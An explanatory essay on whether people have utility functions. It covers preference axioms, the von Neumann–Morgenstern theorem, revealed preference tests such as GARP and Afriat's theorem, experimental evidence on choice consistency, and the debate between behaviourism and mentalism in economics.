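# Revealed preference and whether the human brain contains a utility function

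## Preferences and utility functions

A customer in a canteen can have soup, a sandwich or a salad, and takes the soup. Economists describe choices like this with a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option always gets a higher number, such as 3 for the soup, 2 for the sandwich and 1 for the salad. The description may be accurate without showing whether the customer's brain contains such numbers. The brain may assign a value to each dish and choose the one with the largest, or the customer may have liked yesterday's soup and chosen it again without assigning values to the dishes.

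Much of economics works with revealed preferences, which an observer attributes to people based on what they choose when other options are available. On this approach, a utility function is a compact summary of a person's choices. Some neuroscientists look for the function in brain activity. Other researchers doubt that a person has a single utility function, and see a mixture of drives, habits and emotional reactions that reflection sometimes overrides.

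### The preference relation

The theory starts with a preference relation, which compares options in pairs, without numbers, by which is better for a person or whether they are equally good. Theorists usually define it using the phrase "at least as good as". The customer is indifferent between soup and the sandwich if each is at least as good as the other, and strictly prefers the soup if it is at least as good as the sandwich but not the other way round.

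A ranking needs two properties before numbers can represent it. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person finds at least one at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if soup is at least as good as the sandwich, and the sandwich is at least as good as the salad, then soup is at least as good as the salad.

Completeness is plausible for simple choices, such as what to have for lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder example, in which either two more people in the world learn to read or two more people live to sixty. Many people have no settled view about which is better. Whether this violates completeness depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something. If it is a judgement that one thing is better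 than another, the person may not have made one. Most decision theorists tolerate such gaps, provided the person could fill them in without violating transitivity.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, then B for C, and then hand over C plus a dollar to get A back. They now hold what they began with, less a dollar, and the round can start again. (The argument assumes that they take each trade as it comes. Someone who saw the last trade coming might refuse the first.)

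The philosopher Larry Temkin and others are less sure that rational preferences must always be transitive. A buyer choosing among three cars might compare A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and C and A on looks, and end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. John Broome answers that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, a full description of the option should include that change, which removes the circle. This is a good answer about rationality, but it makes the theory harder to test, because with fine enough descriptions no pattern of choices could ever count as a circle.

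### One ranking, two sets of numbers

For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that a utility function exists. A simple way to build one is to assign each dish the number of dishes on the menu that it is at least as good as, counting itself. The first column below lists these numbers, and the second column describes the same customer.

| Dish | One set of numbers | Another set |
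|---|---|---|
| Soup | 3 | 100 |
| Sandwich | 2 | 2 |
| Salad | 1 | 1 |

The two columns are equally correct because ordinal utility represents only the order of the options. Any renumbering that keeps the order represents the same preferences, so the huge gap between soup and sandwich in the second column means nothing.

A utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, but not every such ranking of infinitely many options. Suppose someone always prefers the bundle with more apples, however small the difference, and uses bananas only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but if the amounts can vary continuously, no utility function represents it. Each amount of apples would need its own interval on the number line, and there are more possible amounts than non-overlapping intervals that fit on the line.

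Ordinal utilities also cannot be averaged to rank gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of options with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the options in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

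### Calibrating a utility from a lottery

Cardinal utility also makes the sizes of differences in utility meaningful. Theorists derive it from preferences between gambles, using a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944.

Suppose the customer can choose between the sandwich (B) for certain and a ticket that gives the soup (A) with some probability and otherwise the salad (C). The customer probably takes the ticket if the chance of A is 95%, and the sandwich if it is 5%. At some probability in between, the customer finds the two options equally good. If this probability is 60% and we set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0, the ticket's utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. B is as good as the ticket, so its utility is also 0.6.

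The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If the salad were 10 and the soup 60, the sandwich would have to be 40, still three fifths of the way up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero and their unit. On both utility scales, the step from salad to sandwich is one and a half times the step from sandwich to soup. But "soup is six times as good as salad" is true only on the second scale, so it doesn't describe the customer's preferences.

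The 0.6 reflects both how much the customer likes the sandwich and their attitude to risk, and these choices alone don't show how much each contributes. A customer who hates gambling might demand a 90% chance of soup before giving up a sandwich they like only moderately, and the procedure would then return 0.9. Moscati notes in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that economists and philosophers still disagree over whether such a function expresses how intensely someone desires an outcome.

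### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The calibration took for granted that the customer values a ticket at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities with each weighted by its probability. Von Neumann, a mathematician, and Morgenstern, an economist, worked out which preferences allow that description. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, with a sure prize as the limiting case, and it has four axioms:

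- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if the person ranks lottery L no lower than M, and M no lower than N, they also rank L no lower than N.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prize.

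A person's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function over the prizes whose expected value ranks lotteries the same way the person does. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The lunch menu shows why the theorem holds. The customer finds the sandwich exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of soup and a 40% chance of salad. By independence, that lottery can replace the sandwich in a coin toss between the sandwich and the salad without making the toss better or worse. The only prizes are then soup and salad, and the chance of soup is half of 60%, or 30%. (This step assumes that the customer cares only about the overall chances, not the number of stages.) Every lottery over the menu can be reduced in the same way to a single chance of soup,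 and the customer prefers the lottery with the bigger chance. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, which for the coin toss is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

Continuity and independence both have critics. Continuity implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for $10. Many people deny this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is less accurate as a description of behaviour, because many people violate it when they face the pairs of gambles that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

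In the theorem, the customer's preferences come first, and the theorist derives the utilities from them. This order matters a great deal for the question about the brain, because the customer never consults the utilities in forming the preferences. The ticket has the higher expected utility because the customer prefers it, not the other way around. An older version of the theory, which the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738, starts with the utility of each prize. Read literally, it describes someone who judges the satisfaction in each prize, multiplies it by the prize's probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the largest total. Many people read this process into the 1944 theorem without noticing that the proof contains no psychology.

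### From pleasure to choice

Utility originally meant a quantity of satisfaction. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer considered a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins one écu if that happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible throw adds half an écu to the average winnings, which are therefore infinite, but no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Cramer explained that people value money by the use they can make of it. He suggested that this value might grow with the square root of the sum, so that four times the money brings twice the satisfaction, which makes the value of the game finite.

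Later in the century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility in terms of pleasure and pain. *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility* (Colander, 2007) describes how Francis Edgeworth, an economist of the late 1800s, argued that utility was directly measurable. Edgeworth put his hopes in the new "physio-psychology". He thought that science would soon be able to measure utility, and he imagined an instrument for doing so, the hedonimeter.

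Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto noticed that the theory of consumer choice needs only the order in which people rank bundles of goods to predict what they will buy at given prices. Utility could be an index of that order rather than a measure of pleasure. In the standard account, this shift to ordinal utility was complete by the time John Hicks's *Value and Capital* appeared in 1939.

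Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* describes Moscati's correction to the standard account, which calls the economists of the 1870s cardinalists. William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras wanted more than cardinal utility in the modern sense provides. To them, measuring meant finding how many times a unit goes into a thing, as with a metre rule and a plank. Such a scale has a true zero, and "twice as much pleasure" makes sense on it. Pareto was not a pure ordinalist either. Lenfant points out in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* that Pareto also allowed people to judge whether a move from A to B improves things more than a move from B to C, which a ranking alone cannot show.

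After von Neumann and Morgenstern reintroduced utility numbers whose differences are meaningful, economists argued for about a decade over what the numbers measured. Some thought at first that they measured pleasure, or at least the felt value of money. By the mid-1950s, according to Lenfant, the prevailing view was that the utility function is an instrument for predicting choices and that measurement is a convention. The economist Robert Strotz wrote in 1953 that measurement is "always invented and never discovered". Economists kept the word "utility", which is one reason people still read a claim about feelings into a theory that no longer makes one.

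### What it can mean to have a utility function

"People have utility functions" can therefore be any of three claims:

- People's choices fit a utility function exactly.
- People's choices fit a utility function approximately.
- People's brains compute a utility for each option and use it to choose.

In principle, a single cycle of strict preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, refutes the claim that a person's choices fit a utility function exactly. Economists run similar tests on records of what people buy. Approximate fit is harder to test, because researchers have to decide how many inconsistent choices to allow and whether a different rule would fit as well. Both claims belong to the representational reading, on which a person's choices can be described as if they maximized a utility function, whatever happens in the brain. On the mechanistic reading, the brain computes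 a value for each option, and comparing these values causes the choice.

Neither reading implies the other. If a customer memorizes a ranked list of dishes and always orders the highest one available, their choices fit a utility function exactly, even though they attach no quantity to any dish. Conversely, a brain might compute a value for every dish and still produce inconsistent choices if those values changed from one minute to the next.

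The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that if someone's preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility, they can be described equally well as maximizing some other quantity, which combines values with beliefs that do not follow the rules of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines whether the two formulas describe different minds or the same mind in two notations. Either way, preferences that fit expected utility perfectly cannot show that the brain calculates it.

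According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers mostly treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists mostly treat them as representations of preferences. The mechanistic reading requires more than psychological reality. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences are real mental states and not just redescriptions of behaviour, but they reject replacing explanations based on mental states with explanations based on brain processes. On their view, an economist can believe in preferences without expecting to find utilities in any particular part of the brain.

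Moscati's *Behavioural and Heuristic Models are As-If Models Too* also challenges the mechanistic reading directly. It argues that the operations in models of choice are too demanding for real people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously, even in models that psychologists designed to be realistic. Part of the argument is that people struggle with sums far simpler than an expected utility. This is strong evidence against deliberate calculation but weaker evidence against unconscious computation, since people judge how far away a cup is from the slightly different images in their two eyes, though hardly any of them could do the trigonometry. Introspection is also a poor guide to unconscious processes. Evidence for or against the mechanistic reading therefore has to come partly from the brain itself, where neuroscientists have found activity that rises and falls with the value of what is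 on offer.

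## How a utility function is inferred from choices

To find brain activity that tracks value, researchers first need to measure what a person values, and they usually infer this from the person's choices. Economists worked out the logic of this inference between 1938 and 1967, without reference to the brain. They wanted to know whether a record of someone's purchases could have come from maximizing a single utility function and, if so, which one.

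### Samuelson's proposal

By the 1930s most economists had given up on measuring pleasure, but they still made assumptions about what shoppers would trade for what. One was that the more bread someone has, the less of other goods they will give up for another loaf. In 1938 Paul Samuelson, a doctoral student at Harvard, questioned this assumption in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* and complained that even modern theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists had conceded that introspection cannot measure utility, and Samuelson pointed out that many people would deny that it can measure these rates of exchange either. The main argument for the assumption, he wrote, was that it led to plausible demand curves.

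Revealed preference theory begins with prices and purchases, which an observer can record. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first over the second. An observer who knows what the shopper could afford can infer this preference without knowing what the shopper felt.

Historians disagree about how radical Samuelson meant this to be. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes the original aim as moving the theory entirely away from mental states such as preference and utility. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, calls this image of the young Samuelson misleading, because Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. The article came out in February of that year, so it may belong to a more experimental phase. Either way, utility stayed in the theory, since later economists turned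 the approach into a test of whether a utility function could explain someone's purchases.

### From the weak axiom to GARP

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on apples and bananas on each of two trips, and the prices change in between.

| Trip | Apple | Banana | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $10 | $8 |
| Second | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $10 | $8 |

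The shopper buys more of whichever fruit costs more. On the first trip, they could have bought the second bundle and had $2 left, so their purchase reveals that they prefer the first bundle. Their purchase on the second trip reveals the opposite preference. No single utility function can explain both purchases if the shopper always wants more fruit.

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) requires that someone who buys one bundle when they could afford another never buys the second when they can afford the first.

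WARP compares only two bundles at a time, so satisfying it does not guarantee that a utility function fits the choices. Suppose a canteen customer has $2 a day to spend on one dish, and the prices change daily.

| Day | Soup | Sandwich | Salad | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | Soup |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | Sandwich |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | Salad |

The customer reveals a preference for soup over the sandwich on Monday, for the sandwich over salad on Tuesday, and for salad over soup on Wednesday. No two of these choices contradict each other, because on each day the third dish was too expensive. WARP therefore holds, but the three preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent.

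In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with the strong axiom, or SARP, which forbids circles of any length. Samuelson acknowledged in the same year that the weak axiom was not quite enough to give utility theory a new foundation.

SARP is also too strict because it does not allow for indifference. Suppose both fruits cost $1 and a shopper likes them equally. One day they buy 3 apples and 1 banana, and the next day 1 apple and 3 bananas. Each bundle costs $4, so the shopper could have bought either one on either day. These choices violate WARP and SARP, although an indifferent person might make them.

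The generalized axiom, GARP, permits such ties. A circle violates GARP only if, somewhere in it, the shopper passed over a bundle that cost less than the one they bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe such a circle as one that contains a strict preference. The price difference matters because the shopper could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on more of something. If they always want more of something, they must strictly prefer the bundle they bought. The choices in both tables above violate GARP because every affordable option the buyer rejected cost less than the purchase.

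### Measuring an inconsistency

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase can cause a failure. In the early 1970s the economist Sydney Afriat proposed a measure of how serious a failure is, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). For a number *e* between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that the shopper preferred the chosen bundle to another only if the other bundle cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the remaining evidence satisfies GARP.

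For the shopper with the apples and bananas, an *e* of 0.9 shrinks each $10 budget to $9. Each rejected bundle cost $8, which is still less than the budget, so the contradiction remains. The same is true for any *e* above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the budget is $8, the same as the cost of each rejected bundle, so the two strict preferences become a tie. GARP allows ties, so the shopper's index is 0.8.

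*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to understand a score below 1. The shopper may be wasting money, because they could have reached the same utility for less. Or they may be unable to tell similar bundles apart, just as people cannot feel a tiny difference in weight. On either account, a score of 0.8 means some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as every bundle that cost up to 80% as much.

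Another measure, the money pump index, is the share of spending that a dealer could extract by exploiting the inconsistency. The dealer could buy 4 apples and 2 bananas for $8 at the first trip's prices, then sell them to the shopper for $10 at the second trip's prices. Buying the other bundle at the second trip's prices and selling it at the first trip's prices earns another $2, for a total of $4, or 20% of the shopper's $20. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another, here one of the two. The choice of index matters little in practice, as Chen and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.81 across four indices.

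The CCEI depends on the worst violation, so one large mistake can lower it more than many small ones. It can also miss a violation, as Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Suppose apples and bananas both cost $1, and someone buys 3 apples and 1 banana when 1 apple and 3 bananas would have cost the same. When bananas go up to $2, they buy the 1 apple and 3 bananas for $7, although the first bundle would have cost only $5. This violates GARP, but even the slightest cut in the first budget removes one of the two comparisons, so the index is still 1. Exact ties like this almost never happen when experimenters draw prices at random.

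### Building a utility function from two purchases

Now suppose the shopper buys 4 apples and 3 bananas on the first trip (A), and 3 apples and 4 bananas on the second (B), at the same prices as in the first table. Each purchase again costs $10, but this time the other bundle would have cost $11. The shopper could not afford B on the first trip or A on the second, so neither purchase shows which of the two they prefer, and the choices satisfy GARP.

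Afriat proved in 1967 that passing this test is enough. For any finite record of purchases at positive prices, the following three statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Each purchase *t* can have a utility u_t and a positive number λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (what *s* costs at *t*'s prices − what *t* costs at those prices).
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function gives every purchase at least as high a value as anything else the shopper could have afforded.

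(Concave means, roughly, that each further helping of the same goods adds no more utility than the one before.)

The number λ_t is the utility of an extra dollar on trip *t*. The inequality means that if bundle *s* would have cost a dollar more than the shopper spent on trip *t*, its utility can exceed that of bundle *t* by at most λ_t. If *s* would have cost less, its utility must be lower.

The inconsistent shopper's purchases cannot satisfy these inequalities. When the shopper bought each bundle, the other would have cost $2 less, so each bundle would need a higher utility than the other.

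Bundles A and B each cost $1 more than the other at the prices where the other was chosen. The two inequalities are therefore u_B − u_A ≤ λ_A and u_A − u_B ≤ λ_B. If we set both λs to 1, the utilities of A and B can differ by up to 1. The simplest solution gives both a utility of 10.

Afriat's proof also shows how to extend these two numbers to every other bundle. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the formula:

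U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases *t*, of u_t + λ_t × (what *x* costs at *t*'s prices − what *t* costs at those prices)

For a bundle of *a* apples and *b* bananas, purchase A gives 10 + (a + 2b − 10), which is a + 2b. Purchase B similarly gives 2a + b. The utility of the bundle is the smaller of the two.

This function explains both purchases. On the first trip a + 2b is what the bundle costs, so it cannot be more than 10, and neither can the utility. Bundle A reaches 10, because its two numbers are 10 and 11. The same argument works for B on the second trip. (A few other affordable bundles also reach 10, but the theorem requires only that nothing affordable is better.)

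But we could also have set the utility of A at 11 and left B at 10, or set B at 11 and left A at 10. Both pairs of values satisfy Afriat's inequalities, and each leads to a different function. The last column below shows what each function predicts if both fruits cost $1, the shopper has $7 and the shop sells half fruits.

| Utility is the smaller of | Utility of A | Utility of B | Predicted purchase |
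|---|---|---|---|
| a + 2b and 2a + b | 10 | 10 | 3.5 apples, 3.5 bananas |
| a + 2b + 1 and 2a + b | 11 | 10 | 4 apples, 3 bananas |
| a + 2b and 2a + b + 1 | 10 | 11 | 3 apples, 4 bananas |

All three functions fit the two trips perfectly, but one makes the shopper indifferent between A and B, another ranks A higher, and the third ranks B higher. These differences are not just a renumbering of the same ordinal utility function, because renumbering never changes the order of the options. The purchases prove that at least one utility function can explain them, but they are not enough to identify a single one.

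The first two purchases limit what the third can be. Suppose the shopper spent the $7 on 5 apples and 2 bananas. That bundle would have cost only $9 on the first trip, so the shopper has shown that A is better. But A also costs $7 at the new prices, so by choosing the new bundle the shopper would be showing that it is at least as good as A. This contradiction violates GARP, and by the same reasoning so would any purchase with more than 4 apples or fewer than 3. We can therefore predict the third purchase to within one apple from the first two trips, provided the shopper's tastes stay the same.

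More purchases at other prices would narrow the range further. Krishnamurthy concludes that it makes little sense to estimate a single best-fitting function, and that the right result is the set of all functions that fit. When a textbook draws someone's preferences as neat curves, the shape is partly the economist's choice, because a finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets can never show that the person's utility function has jumps or is not concave. If any utility function that always favours more explains the purchases, a continuous and concave one does too.

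### Tests that random choices pass

Passing GARP means little if someone with no preferences would probably pass as well. A shopper who picks a random point on each of the two $10 budgets contradicts themselves only if they buy fewer than 3⅓ apples on the first trip, which puts that bundle within the second trip's budget, and fewer than 3⅓ bananas on the second. They could buy anything from 0 to 10 of the cheaper fruit on each trip, so each of these has a probability of one third. The probability of both is one ninth, so the shopper would pass eight times out of nine.

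These two budgets cross, meaning that each allows some bundles that the other does not. If prices stay the same and the shopper's budget doubles, a violation is impossible, because a shopper who spends the whole budget each time can afford the old bundle on the richer day but could not have afforded the new one on the poorer day. Records of ordinary spending often provide a similarly weak test of consistency, since people's incomes can change a lot while the prices of different goods move together.

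A good test therefore needs many budgets that cross at different angles. Researchers often check whether a test is good enough with a method Stephen Bronars published in 1987. They simulate people who choose at random from the same budgets and count how many violate GARP.

### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment with crossing budgets on 1,182 adults from the CentERpanel, an online survey panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a line at random, and the participant chose a position on it that set how many points went into a blue account and a red account. The slope of the line determined how many points in one account the participant had to give up for each extra point in the other. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability,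 and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it chose one of the 25 rounds and paid the participant one euro for every four points that counted in that round.

The participants' average CCEI was 0.881, so on average their budgets had to shrink by about 12% before the violations disappeared. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, whose average was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. Every random chooser violated GARP at least once, while 22.8% of the real participants never did.

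People's choices are much more consistent than random choices would be. Whether they are consistent enough for people to count as utility maximizers depends on the threshold, and theory does not specify one. The economist Hal Varian suggested a score of 0.95, which 45.2% of the participants passed. An earlier version of the experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley used 50 budgets, which is a stricter test, and the average score was still 0.954. The general population is less consistent than the people who usually take part in laboratory experiments.

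Participants under 35 had an average score of 0.920, and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. People with more education and higher incomes scored somewhat higher. Among 517 households, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, age and family. Adding further controls, such as past income, barely changed the link. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. But the experiment doesn't show whether better decision-making led to more wealth or whether managing more money gave people practice with this kind of decision.

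Participants may violate GARP because they misjudge a payoff, slip with the mouse, or use a rule of thumb that produces inconsistent choices across rounds. Their preferences may also change during the experiment. GARP assumes one stable utility function, so it does not distinguish these changes from mistakes.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a person chooses well. Someone who puts every point in the blue account in all 25 rounds gets a perfect 1, because they could be maximizing blue points. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, and blue is often more expensive. In those rounds, this person would do better to switch accounts, whatever their attitude to risk.

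To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision to the data, with the colours swapped. The colours should make no difference to someone who cares only about money, so a sensible participant should be consistent across all 50 decisions. Any choice that puts fewer points in the cheaper account contradicts its mirror image. The average consistency score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Many participants therefore made choices that fit a utility function fairly well, but one that is hard to defend.

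### The laboratory and the supermarket

People might be more consistent when buying food than when dividing points between coloured accounts, because buying food is more familiar. Chen and colleagues compared the two in 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had each customer divide tokens between two accounts 22 times, much as in the Dutch experiment. They also turned two years of records of what the same customers paid for meat and vegetables into 24 monthly budgets for each customer.

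| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Simulated random choosers scoring above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People whose choices clearly beat a shuffled version | 77% | 23% |

In the first three rows, people appear about equally consistent in the experiment and the supermarket, and far from random. The last row replaces the random choosers with a harder comparison. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's own spending shares among that person's budgets 10,000 times, and a person passed if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the original. Most people passed in the experiment, but fewer than a quarter did in the supermarket.

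The two comparisons differ because shoppers have habits. A simulated random chooser might spend almost everything on meat one month and almost nothing on it the next, which real shoppers rarely do. A shopper who keeps the shares within a normal range will therefore look more consistent than the simulation, even if they never respond to prices. Shuffling the shopper's own shares across months preserves that range, so it tests whether each month's share suits that month's prices. This test is harder to pass, but it can't identify consistency in someone who spends nearly the same share on meat every month, even if their preferences are perfectly stable, because shuffling hardly changes anything.

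The kind of good seems to matter as well as the place. In a second experiment, 302 other customers did the task with the two accounts and also divided money between ham and tomatoes. About 86% of them made choices that were more consistent than shuffled versions of those choices when using the accounts, but only 44% did with the food.

The shoppers' scores in the experiment had almost no correlation with their scores in the supermarket, and Chen and colleagues conclude that consistency may be a set of separate skills. This weakens the idea that the Dutch scores measure a general ability to make good decisions, but does not refute it. The same shoppers' supermarket scores had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19 between different periods, and a measure this unstable is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other. Seasons, discounts and shopping experience affected the supermarket scores, and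 a membership card may also record the purchases of a whole family. In the second experiment, where conditions were the same for everyone, scores on different tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41. Some people seem to be more consistent than others across several kinds of decision, at least in experiments.

Economists now use tests like these well beyond shopping, and neuroscientists have given them to patients with brain damage. Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's theorem to test whether a radar that adapts its signals is maximizing a utility function. The test works the same way for a machine as for a shopper because it uses only the available options and the choices made.

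For the same reason, people can get a perfect score by choosing in very different ways. A shopper who always spends half their money on apples and half on bananas will satisfy GARP at any prices. Their purchases maximize the number of apples multiplied by the number of bananas, but the shopper only has to divide the money by two. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Geoffroy de Clippel and others, in which participants whose choices fitted a utility function were often following simple rules that mimic utility maximization.

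## Whether a preference is a pattern of choice or a state of mind

A shopper who always splits their money evenly and one who carefully compares every bundle can leave the same record of purchases. On one view, the difference in how they choose doesn't matter, because a preference is only a pattern of choice. Most philosophers of economics think instead that a preference is a state of the person that helps to cause their choices. The dispute affects what counts as evidence, because interviews and brain scans may have little to add if preferences are only patterns of choice.

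"Revealed preference theory" refers both to the tools of the last section, such as Afriat's theorem, and to the claim that preferences are patterns of choice. Philosophers call this claim behaviourism. The opposing view, mentalism, is that preferences are states of mind. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) accepts the tools but rejects behaviourism.

### Mindless economics

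The best-known defence of behaviourism in economics is *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that appeared in 2005 and came out in a book in 2008. Dietrich and List find three claims in it:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about what people choose.
- The content of an economic theory is what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.
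- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function.

The argument for using only choices starts from the data economists have. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, quotes the main passage. Gul and Pesendorfer write that no physiological examination can identify a person's coefficient of risk aversion, a number for how strongly they dislike gambles. They also argue that a theory inspired by psychology adds nothing if it predicts no new choices. If it does predict new choices, economists can test it on choices, and the psychology that inspired it no longer matters.

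Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that different disciplines use the same words for different things. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Pesendorfer contrasts two statements about risk aversion. Some neuroeconomists attribute much of it to fear, which they trace to a brain region called the amygdala. A finance textbook defines it by a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Because this definition does not involve the amygdala, no discovery about the amygdala can refute it. The essay also makes the argument in reverse, in a passage that Econlib (2006) reproduces. If drug addicts' purchases turned out to satisfy the strong axiom, nobody would conclude that the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion, does not exist.

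On this view, economists can still take ideas from psychology. Pesendorfer's example is the economist David Kreps's 1979 work on the wish to keep one's options open. Suppose someone has a lottery ticket and will buy an expensive car if they win and nothing if they lose. Before the draw, they would rather keep both options than commit to either. An ordinary utility maximizer who knew their future tastes would value a menu only for its best item, so a spare option would add nothing. Kreps worked out which choices between menus fit someone who is unsure what they will want later. One condition is that adding an item never makes a menu worse. Although the idea came from psychology, anyone can test the theory by watching people choose between menus.

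The claim about content is harder to accept. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people judge each option against the one they expect to end up with, and feel any shortfall as a loss. Someone who expects to keep a mug may refuse a price they would have accepted if they had expected to sell it. Pesendorfer states that the choices this theory allows are exactly those of a person who can compare any two options but may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. On the behaviourist view, the theory therefore just drops transitivity, and the feeling of loss is not part of its content. Kőszegi and Rabin regard the feeling as real. Two people could make the same choices from every menu, one because they feel losses and the other because their tastes are circular, and it would be odd to insist that they were no different.

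### The billiard player and the brain

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, had already given economists a reason not to worry about how people reach their decisions. In a passage quoted by the magazine Evonomics, he says that expert billiard players shoot as if they knew the formulas for the best angles and could do the calculations instantly. Nobody believes they do this, but players who couldn't somehow get much the same result would not be experts.

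This argument is weaker than Gul and Pesendorfer's, since it allows for something in the players' heads that an economist can safely leave out. It also depends on how practiced the person is. Someone who has bought groceries for thirty years is more like the billiard player than someone choosing a first pension is. Colin Camerer, one of the founders of neuroeconomics, wrote in a comment on the Econlib post that rational choice theory is a useful limiting case for people who have learned a lot.

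In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replies to Gul and Pesendorfer that nobody can prove a definition of economics as the study of choice data wrong, but that the definition gives no reason to think other data are useless. Economists want to predict choices, and past choices are a poor guide to demand for a product unlike anything people have bought before. Camerer compares the person with a firm. Until the 1970s economists treated a firm as a single unit that turns labour and capital into goods. Later they modelled the contracts between shareholders, managers and workers, and kept the simpler model for problems where it was good enough.

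Camerer also describes an experiment on many people's dislike of bets with unknown odds. Researchers estimated the strength of this dislike from participants' choices and found that the estimates correlated with activity in part of the frontal cortex, as measured by brain scans. From this correlation, they predicted a value of 0.85 for people with no activity there. The estimate from the choices of patients with damage to that area was 0.82. This is a single comparison, and the researchers could get a number from the scans only because they had first matched them with choices. Still, it shows that evidence from the brain can help predict what a new group of people will choose.

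### Acting on a false belief

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses Romeo to show that choices alone do not reveal preferences. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb, believes she is dead and takes poison. But she is alive, and he could have waited and left with her. If people prefer whatever they choose, Romeo preferred death to a life with Juliet.

The problem also arises in everyday choices. In an example Beck repeats, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions. Two people can also make the same choice from opposite preferences. In an example from Guala's *Preferences* (2019), Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed, while Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it.

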